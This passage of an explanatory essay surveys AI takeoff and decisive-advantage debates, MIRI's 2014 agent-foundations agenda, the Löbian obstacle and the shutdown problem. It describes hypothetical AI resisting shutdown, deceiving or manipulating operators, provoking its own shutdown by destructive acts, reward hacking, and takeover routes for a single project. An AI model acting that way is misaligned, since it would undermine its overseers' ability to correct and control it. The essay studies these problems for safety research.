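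A participant in Grace's reading group also discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Paul Christiano pointed out that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces.

The participant thought the estimate set the bar too high, because a project might dominate without producing half of everything. It could concentrate on defeating armies or steal what others produced. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that if a firm became that rich, governments would be more likely to seize its property than to let it seize theirs. He did see one way for a small firm to gain a great deal of power. If the world suddenly discovered that AI research mattered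 more than anything else, a company's share of the world's resources might jump from 0.01 per cent to 90 per cent, but this would have to happen fast enough to take others by surprise.

Another reader cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Others replied that disease and large numbers of local allies had helped the Spanish. Years later, Daniel Kokotajlo thought the allies made the example better, because an AI could find human allies too.

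### What a head start is worth

The earlier formula for the value of a lead, 2^(*L*/*d*), puts numbers on Bostrom's comparison. If the lead *L* is six months, the ratio depends on the doubling time *d* as follows:

| Doubling time | Capability ratio |
|---|---|
| Twelve months | 1.4 |
| Three months | 4 |
| Two weeks | about 8,000 |

The formula takes it for granted that the lead stays at six months. Whether it grows, shrinks or stays the same depends on how strongly a project's existing capability speeds up its further progress. A simple way to represent this is

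d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^*p*

where *A* is a project's capability, *c* is a constant and *p* is the strength of the feedback. If *p* is 0, capability rises by the same amount each year, however capable the project already is. If *p* is 1, it rises by the same percentage each year, which is exponential growth. If *p* is more than 1, the percentage itself keeps rising.

Now suppose that two projects follow this equation with the same *c* and *p*, and that they share nothing. Call the leader's capability *A*₁, the follower's *A*₂, and their ratio *R*. Each project's percentage growth rate is *cA*^(*p*−1), so the ratio changes according to

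d(ln *R*)/d*t* = *c*(*A*₁^(*p*−1) − *A*₂^(*p*−1))

The right-hand side is positive only if *p* is more than 1. In that case the leader grows by a larger percentage than the follower, and the ratio increases. If *p* equals 1, the ratio stays constant, and if *p* is less than 1, the follower slowly catches up in relative terms.

The next table gives the ratio for two projects that start with capabilities of 1.31 and 1, with *c* set to 1 per year:

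| Months from the start | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 12 | 1.20 | 1.31 | 1.78 |
| 18 | 1.17 | 1.31 | 4 |
| 20 | 1.16 | 1.31 | 16 |

In the last column the follower is three months behind at the start and three months behind at the end. The ratio widens because each month contains more and more progress. (In month 21 the equation would give the leader infinite capability, so in reality some limit has to interrupt the growth before then.)

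Trade can remove this effect. Suppose all the projects sell one another their improvements, so that each one's percentage growth rate depends on their combined capability. Then they all grow by the same percentage, and the ratio stays at 1.31 even if *p* is well above 1. Hanson expected something close to this, with explosive growth and no project pulling away.

Leaks and imitation work more gradually. Suppose the follower also copies the leader, closing a fraction *m* of the remaining gap per year, and let *g* be the percentage rate at which it would grow from its own research. For a small lead, the ratio then widens only if (*p* − 1)*g* is greater than *m*. In the last column of the table, *g* starts at 100 per cent a year. If *m* is also 100 per cent, the lead shrinks until the follower's own growth rate has roughly doubled, then widens. So a follower that copies at a fixed speed eventually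 falls further behind if research keeps accelerating. If AI speeds up copying too, the leader may never pull far ahead.

### Can a project pull ahead when everyone is improving?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) started from Christiano's expectation that the arrival of advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Even then, he gave at least a 30 per cent chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

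He first argued from history. He thought that several times in the last 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier. The best wooden fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought Germany in 1939 could have defeated the combined armies of 1910. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, a thirty-year lead would be equivalent to one of between about four months and three years, and companies often have leads that long.

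He then argued that a project could keep its lead by hoarding its discoveries, without producing more innovations than the rest of the world combined. The leader can use its own secrets as well as everything others publish, so it has more to work with than any single rival, even though most discoveries happen elsewhere. Leaks would reduce the lead, but he expected them to speed up much less than research, since people and institutions would be much the same as before. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make a bomb. A leader could also afford not to sell its discoveries for a while. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company kept funding it.

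Several commenters disputed this argument. One doubted the historical example, because a Germany sent back from 1939 to 1910 would soon run out of fuel and munitions that the older economy couldn't supply. Wei Dai thought that if AI research was driving such extraordinary growth, even Google couldn't afford it without earning some of the money back. But a company could sell the use of its AI without revealing how the AI worked, as Google does with its search engine. Christiano argued more generally that a project that sells its inventions can spend the money on making more, so one that refuses to sell will fall behind its ordinary competitors. Investors rich enough to support a secretive project one year would be relatively poor a few years later. Kokotajlo answered that a government could tax the growing economy to fund a secret project. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull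 ahead of the others and win a war, but he didn't think a company could.

A few months later, Kokotajlo found a mistake in his argument that none of the commenters had noticed. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose that a leader has 90 secret ideas and its nearest rival gains 30 ideas a year. The leader is three years ahead. If general progress then speeds up tenfold and the rival gains 300 ideas a year, the same 90 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months. In the formula above, *L* and *d* have shrunk together, so the capability ratio is no larger than before.

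Kokotajlo compared two projects that rely entirely on their own discoveries to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As the cars accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The lead car gets slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

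Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that gradual progress spread over many projects tends to prevent a decisive advantage. He still thought a company might get one if it was doing about 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also thought a company might gain control of the US government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks, without needing to defeat it in a war.

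One reply to the review revived part of his case. If leaks and spying depend on human society, they may speed up less than technology does, which would make hoarding easier. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but couldn't say whether it would help enough. He predicted only that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in the past. The rate of copying, *m* in the model above, therefore matters as much to the disagreement as the rate of research, and nobody in these exchanges had measured it.

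### The condition for a software explosion

There is more evidence on the strength of the feedback itself. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines what would happen once AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers. The report is for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It assumes a fixed stock of computer chips, so better software is the only source of progress.

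The simplest model contains one AI, which writes one research paper a month. After two papers, researchers know how to run AIs twice as efficiently, so the same chips can run two. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. But if the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes 1.5 months, and if each later doubling also needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the model passes through an infinite number of doublings within eight months. Progress accelerates if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before, and slows if it needs more.

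Eth and Davidson summarize this with a single number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles each time total research to date doubles. Software means everything that improves AI without adding chips. It doubles when the same AI can run on half the compute, or when ability improves by an equally useful amount. Growth explodes if *r* is above 1, fizzles if it is below 1, and is exponential if it is exactly 1.

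This number fits into the growth model of the previous section. If software *S* is proportional to cumulative research raised to the power *r*, and AIs do all the research at a speed proportional to *S*, then *S* grows at a rate proportional to *S*^(2 − 1/*r*). So *p* equals 2 − 1/*r*, which is above 1 exactly when *r* is above 1. The last column of the table, where *p* is 1.5, corresponds to an *r* of 2.

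Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the work by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. The research group Epoch did this for several fields. Its central estimate for computer vision (recognising images) was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (an optimisation method), and 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs. Eth and Davidson raised their overall estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for improvements these measurements leave out.

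Eth and Davidson then lowered their estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because past software researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, while the model keeps the supply fixed. They leave open whether clever AI researchers might get round this with smaller, better-designed experiments. Training a new AI can take months, which is another possible obstacle, but they thought this would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. For instance, if the first training run takes two months and each run takes three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into eight months. They put the chance of an explosion at 30 to 60 per cent, assuming that the number of chips stayed the same and people didn't step in to stop it.

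Based on these estimates, Yudkowsky's 2008 argument is about half right. He was right that steady exponential growth requires a coincidence, because *r* has to be exactly 1, but we can't tell from the evidence whether *r* will be above or below 1. Eth and Davidson also suggest that people might keep growth close to exponential without any coincidence. During the COVID pandemic, governments imposed restrictions when infections rose and dropped them when infections fell, which kept the number of people each patient infected close to 1 for long periods. Governments might treat AI progress the same way.

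### Does an explosion produce one winner?

The condition on *r* concerns whether progress accelerates, and it applies equally to a hundred laboratories that share their results and to one that keeps them secret. The estimates come from the published work of entire fields, where researchers read one another's papers, so they don't measure how fast a single company would improve using only its own discoveries.

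The report does, however, contain a possible answer to Hanson's question of how one project could out-innovate the rest of the world. Eth and Davidson estimate that the world has hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, most of whom don't work on the most advanced systems. The first company to automate AI research could soon have the equivalent of millions of excellent researchers, and its own research might then outweigh everyone else's. This advantage would last until a rival automated its research too, so how long that takes matters a great deal.

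Even a fizzle could open up a wide gap for a while. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, software doubles in the first month after automation and *r* is 0.7, so each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. If a rival automates its own research six months after the leader, the leader's software will by then be about thirteen times as good as the rival's. The ratio then narrows, because *r* is below 1. An explosion must also end, since there is some limit to what a fixed number of chips can do. The leader slows down as it approaches that limit, and its rivals can catch up. To stay ahead, the leader would have to use its temporary lead to gain a lasting advantage.

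Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether a leading country could pull far ahead through economic growth alone. If growth keeps accelerating, and countries neither trade nor copy one another, the largest economy will eventually produce almost all of the world's output. If countries do trade, the largest group of trading partners pulls ahead instead. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output, so the other countries would outgrow it if they traded among themselves. To leave the rest behind, a country would need more than half of world output, either alone or together with its allies. Forethought thinks it plausible that AI could raise one country's share that much, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

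Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. The most serious objection it considers is that countries copy one another. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of its o1 model made it much easier for others to build similar systems. The announcement included a graph showing that the model did better with more computing power for thinking. Competing American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad. A superintelligent AI might, for example, direct workers in German factories to build advanced robots, which would then be in Germany.

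A participant in a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought secrecy would be easier than it sounds. Once AIs did all the research, no human would know the important secrets, so foreign spies would have nobody to recruit. A small country with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, might then outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. This depends on the AIs being reliable enough not to leak anything themselves.

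Forethought also considers whether a single company could do it. A company is easier to coordinate than a country, but it would need factories and machines as well as AI. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. Suppose the company gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI, acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, and then has nine months before a rival catches up. To exceed the world's current total, its capital would have to double roughly every month, which would bring it to $512 trillion. Forethought estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double after human-level AI arrives, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion. The author later added that faster doubling would be more plausible after a software explosion, but still called the outcome unlikely. The company would also need its government not to intervene.

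## Which problems did MIRI's 2014 agenda choose, and which of them assume a single project?

MIRI chose the problems in its technical agenda about ten years before Forethought made these estimates, when there was little evidence about how far one project could pull ahead. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, named three challenges facing anyone who builds an AI more intelligent than people:

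- making an agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals) that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it
- stating beneficial goals precisely enough for a machine
- making sure that the agent helps its programmers improve it, since the first version will contain mistakes

Soares and Fallenstein expected that an advanced agent would, by default, have reasons to deceive its operators and resist correction, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference. Four of their six proposed research topics concern the first challenge, where they had found the most questions they could start on, and each of the other two challenges has one topic.

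### Six topics and their examples

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of such agents before anyone built one, and they used chess to explain why. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board doesn't determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player, which would trace every possible continuation and work backwards from the results. No computer can search that whole tree, but programmers who understand it know what their shortcuts approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of understanding for general intelligence.

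One topic in the agenda, realistic world-models, concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every environment a computer could simulate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. But this predictor is outside its environment and only receives signals from it, whereas a real AI runs on hardware inside the world. The AI also has to connect its goals to a picture of the world that may change. Suppose its programmers told it to make diamond, defined as an arrangement of atoms. If it later models the world with quantum physics, it has to work out what in the new model counts as an atom.

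The agenda includes decision theory because an agent has to compare what would happen if it took each of several actions, though it will take only one. Soares and Fallenstein's example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A program that plays against an exact copy of itself will make the same move as the copy, so it does better by cooperating. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and recommends betrayal. It's also unclear how to reason about an opponent that makes the same move only 98 per cent of the time.

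Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. For example, someone who drops a ball into a box containing an elaborate machine with two exits may have the machine's full blueprint and still not know where the ball will come out. Standard probability theory allows for doubt about which machine is in the box, but it assumes that anyone who has the blueprint also knows which exit the ball will take. Most real reasoning involves logical uncertainty, because nobody has time to work out every consequence of what they know.

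A system that designs a smarter successor can't check the design by working out everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be smarter. Soares and Fallenstein called reasoning under this limit Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge. They contrasted the software of a military drone, which engineers can verify against rules of engagement, with an AI serving as the general of a whole war. The LessWrong entry *Vingean reflection* gives the chess computer Deep Blue as an example of people reasoning successfully under this limit. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched for moves, so they had good reason to believe it would try to win.

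The third challenge covers error-tolerant design, especially corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Soares and Fallenstein also considered agents that have little effect on the world, but found "little effect" hard to define, because an AI's memory is physical and whatever it tells its programmers changes what they do.

The last topic, value learning, is about how an AI could learn goals from examples, since nobody can write out everything people care about. Suppose programmers label scenes of happy people as good and scenes of suffering people as bad. The simplest rule that fits the labels may be that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and the AI might then build large numbers of smiling mechanical dolls. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the AI to notice when its examples are ambiguous and ask for clarification. A smarter AI might work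 out what its makers meant on its own, but it wouldn't necessarily care, just as people who understand why sex evolved still use contraception.

The agenda's web page, MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, lists a supporting paper on each of the six topics.

### What people can't leave to the machines

Soares and Fallenstein left out many problems that they thought were important. They wanted topics that few other people were studying and that had concrete questions researchers could make progress on immediately. They left out program verification, which means proving that software meets its specification, because other people were already studying it. A topic also had to help people build aligned systems in particular, and it had to be work that people couldn't safely delegate to AI.

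The delegation test builds on Good's argument. If early smarter-than-human systems can do research, people only need to solve beforehand what a minimal reliable general system requires, and that system can help with the rest. The danger is delegating work that a flawed system has no reason to do well. Soares (2015), in *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, gave the example of machine vision. A human-level AI with poor vision has a reason to improve it, because seeing better helps with almost any goal, but an AI with the wrong goals may never have a reason to fix them.

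The argument is strong for value learning and corrigibility. It is weaker for decision theory and logical uncertainty, because better reasoning, like better vision, is useful for almost any goal. Soares and Fallenstein asked why people shouldn't build a system that makes good enough decisions, keep it to areas where they trust it, and let it develop a better decision theory. They answered that people didn't yet know enough to be confident in the result, and that it is risky to hand over a task before understanding it. For example, someone who doesn't understand Bayesian probability can't ask a machine for better approximations to it, only for "good ways to update probabilities". This shows that people need some theory first, but not how much.

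### Why can't an AI trust a successor that reasons as it does?

An AI could be designed to rewrite itself only if it can prove that the new version is safe. MIRI acknowledged in *New report* (2015), which announced the supporting paper on Vingean reflection, that real AIs are unlikely to rely entirely on formal proofs. It studied proofs because they seemed the best available model of reasoning about a system whose actions one can't predict.

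*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent of this kind. It has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. Another component, which need not be trusted, suggests alternatives. Each alternative must come with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. Utility is a numerical score for how good an outcome is. The agent checks the proof and takes the alternative if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the default. The proofs use a formal theory *T*, a set of axioms and rules such as standard set theory.

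The agent's designers can see that this is safe. The agent either takes the default or has a proof that something else is at least as good, so it never does worse than the default as long as everything *T* proves is true.

Now suppose that the suggested action is a rewrite, after which a successor with the same design and the same theory will make the decisions. The agent tries to repeat its designers' argument:

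1. By reading the successor's code, the agent proves that the successor will either take its own default or have a proof in *T* that another action is at least as good.
2. If the successor takes its default, there is nothing more to prove, provided this default is at least as good as the old one.
3. If the successor has a proof, its action really is at least as good, because whatever *T* proves is true.

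The designers can take step 3 because they trust *T*. The agent has to take it inside *T*, so for each relevant statement *φ* it needs to prove

□*φ* → *φ*

where □*φ* means "*T* proves *φ*" and the arrow means "implies". Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, blocks this. If *T* proves □*φ* → *φ*, then *T* already proves *φ*. In the words of *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

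The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about □. If *T* proves something, it can also prove that it proves it. If *T* proves both an implication and its first half, it proves the second half, and *T* can itself prove that this is so. Finally, *T* can prove that □*φ* implies □□*φ*. The proof also needs a sentence *ψ* that refers to itself, constructed so that *T* proves *ψ* equivalent to □*ψ* → *φ* ("if *T* proves this sentence, then *φ*"). Assume that *T* proves □*φ* → *φ*. Then:

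1. *T* proves *ψ* → (□*ψ* → *φ*), from the way *ψ* is built.
2. Applying □ throughout, *T* proves □*ψ* → (□□*ψ* → □*φ*).
3. *T* also proves □*ψ* → □□*ψ*, so it proves □*ψ* → □*φ*.
4. Together with the assumption, this means that *T* proves □*ψ* → *φ*.
5. That statement is equivalent to *ψ*, so *T* proves *ψ*, and therefore also □*ψ*.
6. From □*ψ* and □*ψ* → *φ*, *T* proves *φ*.

In the agent's case, *φ* is the statement that a given action is at least as good as the successor's default. If *T* had an axiom that all its own proofs of such statements are correct, it would prove the statement for every action, and the agent could approve anything. Without the axiom, the agent can't approve even an obviously safe rewrite. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

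The obstacle extends beyond agents that prove theorems about their own code. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use logics of knowledge or belief that become inconsistent in the same way once they allow self-reference. The paper proposes two replacement logics.

Fallenstein and Soares also showed that too much trust is dangerous, using an example that doesn't depend on formal logic. An agent has the goal of pressing a button at some point. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a good argument that a later version will, so waiting looks fine. Every later version reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares called this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't prove that waiting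 is safe, so it presses the button immediately. The Löbian obstacle protects the agent in this case, and any solution to the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

One fix is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let *T*₀ be standard set theory. *T*₁ is *T*₀ plus axioms stating that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, *T*₂ adds the same for *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₇ can trust a successor that uses *T*₆, because the axioms of *T*₇ state that whatever *T*₆ proves is true, but it can't trust one that uses *T*₇ in the same way. The successor can trust only a successor that uses *T*₅, so after seven rewrites the agent has reached *T*₀ and can't justify another. Starting from *T*₁₀₀₀ would allow more rewrites, but each would still leave the AI with a weaker theory for judging the next, whereas a seed AI is supposed to get better at judging its own changes.

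Fallenstein had found a more promising repair in 2013, an endless sequence of theories in which each can trust the next. An agent that uses these theories can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. But the trust covers only certain statements, roughly those that a computer could refute, if false, by checking one moment after another, such as "the AI never destroys the world". Fallenstein and Soares showed that an agent can put its goal into this form if it gives less weight to rewards the further they are in the future, but they still considered the problem open.

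Others tried to avoid the problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act, as a theorem-proving assistant. In a self-modifying AI, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Another approach is to use probabilities instead of proofs. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, noted that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. However, one early probabilistic system still ran into the procrastination paradox.

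Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) later proved in *Understanding Trust* that some agents that maximise expected utility have no reason to modify themselves if the world rewards them only for their behaviour. One of their proofs also assumes that the agent's separate decisions already work well together. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it comes close to assuming that the agent can trust itself.

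The obstacle applies to an AI that requires proof before it replaces itself. An AI that accepts strong evidence can still do so, just as companies replace an AI model after testing its successor. But such an AI has no guarantee that its goals will survive a million rewrites.

### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied an agent that may not want people to rewrite it. They called an agent corrigible if it at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It should also repair broken safety measures or report the damage, and ensure that anything it builds is corrigible too.

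Penalising deception isn't enough, because the agent would still have a reason to mislead its programmers and would look for a way that the definition of deception didn't cover. Soares and colleagues compared such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Making the agent uncertain about its goals isn't enough either. An agent that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and find out for itself what satisfies them, might compare opiates with stimulants, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

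Soares and colleagues reduced corrigibility to a single button, not because they expected to attach one to a real AI but because the small case was easier to analyse. The agent takes an action, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The designers want a utility function with five properties:

- It makes the agent shut down if someone presses the button.
- It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
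- It gives the agent no reason to cause one.
- It makes the agent pass on the shutdown behaviour to any system it creates.
- Otherwise, it makes the agent do its normal job.

The obvious design scores the agent on its normal work if nobody presses the button, and gives it a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. The difficulty is choosing the reward. Suppose that normal work is worth 10 points and that the chance of a press is 50 per cent. By doing slightly worse work, worth 9 points, the agent can change that chance to 10 or 90 per cent. Its expected scores are:

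| Reward for shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Makes a press unlikely | Makes a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the reward for shutting down is 0, the agent does best by stopping its programmers from pressing the shutdown button. If it is 20, the agent does best by making them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of 10 works only until the agent's prospects change. If it wins a lottery, for example, it would lose more by shutting down than before, so it again has a reason to prevent shutdown.

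In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) had proposed a way to keep the two sides in balance. He imagined an AI guarded by someone holding a detonator. An AI that wanted to misbehave would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard, but it would have no reason to do so if it were indifferent to the explosion.

In Soares and colleagues' version, the agent's score after a press is its score for shutting down plus a correction that depends on its first action, *a*:

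*f*(*a*) = E[*U*_N | no press; *a*] − E[*U*_S | press; *a*]

Here *U*_N is the score for normal work, *U*_S is the score for shutting down, and E is the average the agent expects. When someone presses the button, the correction adds the score the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. For any action the agent takes, its expected score is then the same with or without a press. The agent still shuts down when someone presses the button, but it won't give up any expected score to make a press more or less likely.

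The agent also won't give up anything to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software to run the heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop when someone presses the button would take a little time. Leaving this out would lower the agent's score for shutting down, but the correction exactly offsets the loss, so the agent leaves it out.

In the other failure, the agent behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, which gives it a reason to have the button pressed whenever things go badly. Suppose it earns 10 points if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays up only on heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. Soares and colleagues feared that a more capable agent might plan to do something destructive after every disappointment so that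 people would shut it down.

They concluded that nobody had solved the shutdown problem. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, helped explain why it is hard by proving theorems that apply to a wider class of agents than the 2015 results did. Under some innocuous-looking conditions, agents that prefer the button pressed or unpressed will try to get the result they prefer. Agents that distinguish finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have such a preference. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button later. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown the AI's goal, and argues that designers can overcome the obvious problem that the AI would manipulate people into turning it off.

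### Would twenty firms have the same problems?

All six topics would still matter if twenty firms were building AI in parallel. Only trust in successors depends on an AI redesigning itself or building a smarter one.

| Topic | Needs an AI that builds its successor? | What twenty firms would change |
|---|---|---|
| World-models | No | Each AI has to model others as capable as itself |
| Decision theory | No | It matters more, because the AIs deal with one another |
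| Logical uncertainty | No | Very little |
| Trust in successors | Yes | People and rivals may have time to check each generation |
| Corrigibility | No | Every firm needs it, but others might contain one firm's failure |
| Value learning | No | Every firm needs it |

A company selling an ordinary AI assistant that cannot rewrite its own code needs the assistant to learn what its users want and to accept correction, whether the company is ten years ahead of its rivals or a week behind them.

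Decision theory looks more useful in the industry-wide picture than in the single-project one, because it could help rival AIs trust each other. Soares and Fallenstein cited a result by Mihály Bárász and colleagues about programs that can read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma once. One such program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, and defects otherwise. When two copies of it meet, a proof that both will cooperate would make both cooperate. This has the form □*φ* → *φ*, so Löb's theorem, which also stops an AI from trusting its successor, implies that the proof exists and both copies cooperate.

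MIRI's researchers also studied worlds that several powerful AIs share, rather than ones that a single AI dominates. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) calls it a "pretty fundamental flaw" that the standard ideal learners can't exist in an environment with other systems as powerful as themselves. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) describes learning agents that can. Given enough time, some of these agents settle into strategies where none could gain much by changing only its own behaviour. The result is purely theoretical.

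The problem of trusting successors assumes recursive self-improvement but not a single project, because each of twenty competing firms might have an AI that designs the next one. The number of projects does affect how much certainty developers need. If each generation takes months and rivals are nearly as capable, people can test a new system before relying on it, and one firm's mistake need not be permanent. If one AI goes through many generations in a week and far surpasses its rivals, nobody else may be able to correct its mistakes, so developers would need something like a proof that its successors can be trusted. Demski and colleagues have since widened the question to include trust between different AIs and between AIs and people.

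### What the agenda contains about projects

Soares and Fallenstein wrote almost entirely about one agent and its programmers. They used the phrase "decisive advantage" once, for an agent that goes along with its programmers until it is strong enough to defy them. Other AIs appear only in the discussion of decision theory, as players in games, apart from an agent's own successors and creations.

One sentence in the original version does suggest rivals. According to it, teams may have "incentives to cut corners or take risks" if people learn how to set off an intelligence explosion before they learn how to align the result. The revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), omits this sentence and instead describes a risky period in which powerful systems exist long before the tools to use them safely.

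Both versions warn that operators with total control over a superintelligent system could put unprecedented power "into the hands of a small few". The revised version also refers to agents with "a dominant ability to determine the future", where the original had only "a great ability to control the future". This wording comes closest to the single-project picture, but it describes how powerful the systems might be, not how many there will be or who will own them. The agenda cites *Superintelligence* for several claims, including those about an intelligence explosion, but doesn't repeat Bostrom's analysis of leads. Neither version predicts that one project will win or that many will coexist.

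The agenda also doesn't cover criminals or governments misusing an AI that works as intended, firms competing for customers, or regulation. Soares and Fallenstein ended by asking what would happen if society failed to reject unsafe systems, but not who should reject them. They had looked for neglected technical problems, so leaving out a subject doesn't show that they thought it unimportant. They also mostly set aside whose values an AI should learn, a question Yudkowsky had tried to answer with CEV.

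### What became of the research programme

MIRI added a second agenda, on machine learning, in 2016 and later regrouped much of the first. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* treats logical uncertainty, Solomonoff's problem and changing pictures of the world as parts of the single question of how an agent can understand a world that contains it.

After MIRI turned to policy, it stopped hosting this research. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated it as part of a change of strategy. In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), one participant complained that the research still had no new institution to host it. A network set up for several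 former members had received relatively little money.

Soares and Yudkowsky had meanwhile lost confidence in the whole approach. According to a footnote quoted in a comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), both thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. Like Wei Dai, they wanted people to enhance human intelligence first. The 2014 delegation argument required people to solve the hardest problems so that machines could safely do the rest, and Soares and Yudkowsky now doubted that people could solve those problems without enhancement.

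Opinions differ on what the programme achieved. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The vocabulary has lasted, and philosophers such as Thornley still work on the shutdown problem, but the theorems have had less practical effect. Demski has continued the work on successors, at one point without funding, and he and his colleagues wrote in 2025 that it had a long way to go before it could offer significant practical advice.

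Proofs may still have a place in self-improving systems. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in program verification and large language models makes it worth returning to programs that inspect and modify themselves, as long as every modification comes with a proof. Fallenstein and Soares's agent followed almost the same rule.

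## What did the machine-learning agendas of 2016 count as a safety problem?

MIRI's 2014 agenda concerned agents that nobody could yet build. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues chose problems that researchers could study in the systems of the time. They dealt only with accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of an AI system. This definition excluded deliberate misuse. They supported work on privacy, fairness, security and the economic effects of AI, but left those subjects to others.

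### Five ways for a cleaning robot to go wrong

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot learns largely by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the designers' code calculates, and the rule for calculating it is the objective.

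Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong. The designers may write down the wrong objective. They may know the right objective, or be able to judge results by asking a person, but find it impractical to check often. Or the objective may be right, but the system does harm because it has learned too little or learned from poor data.

| Source of the accident | Problem | What the robot might do |
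|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because the direct route is quicker |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Switch off its camera because it earns reward for seeing no mess |
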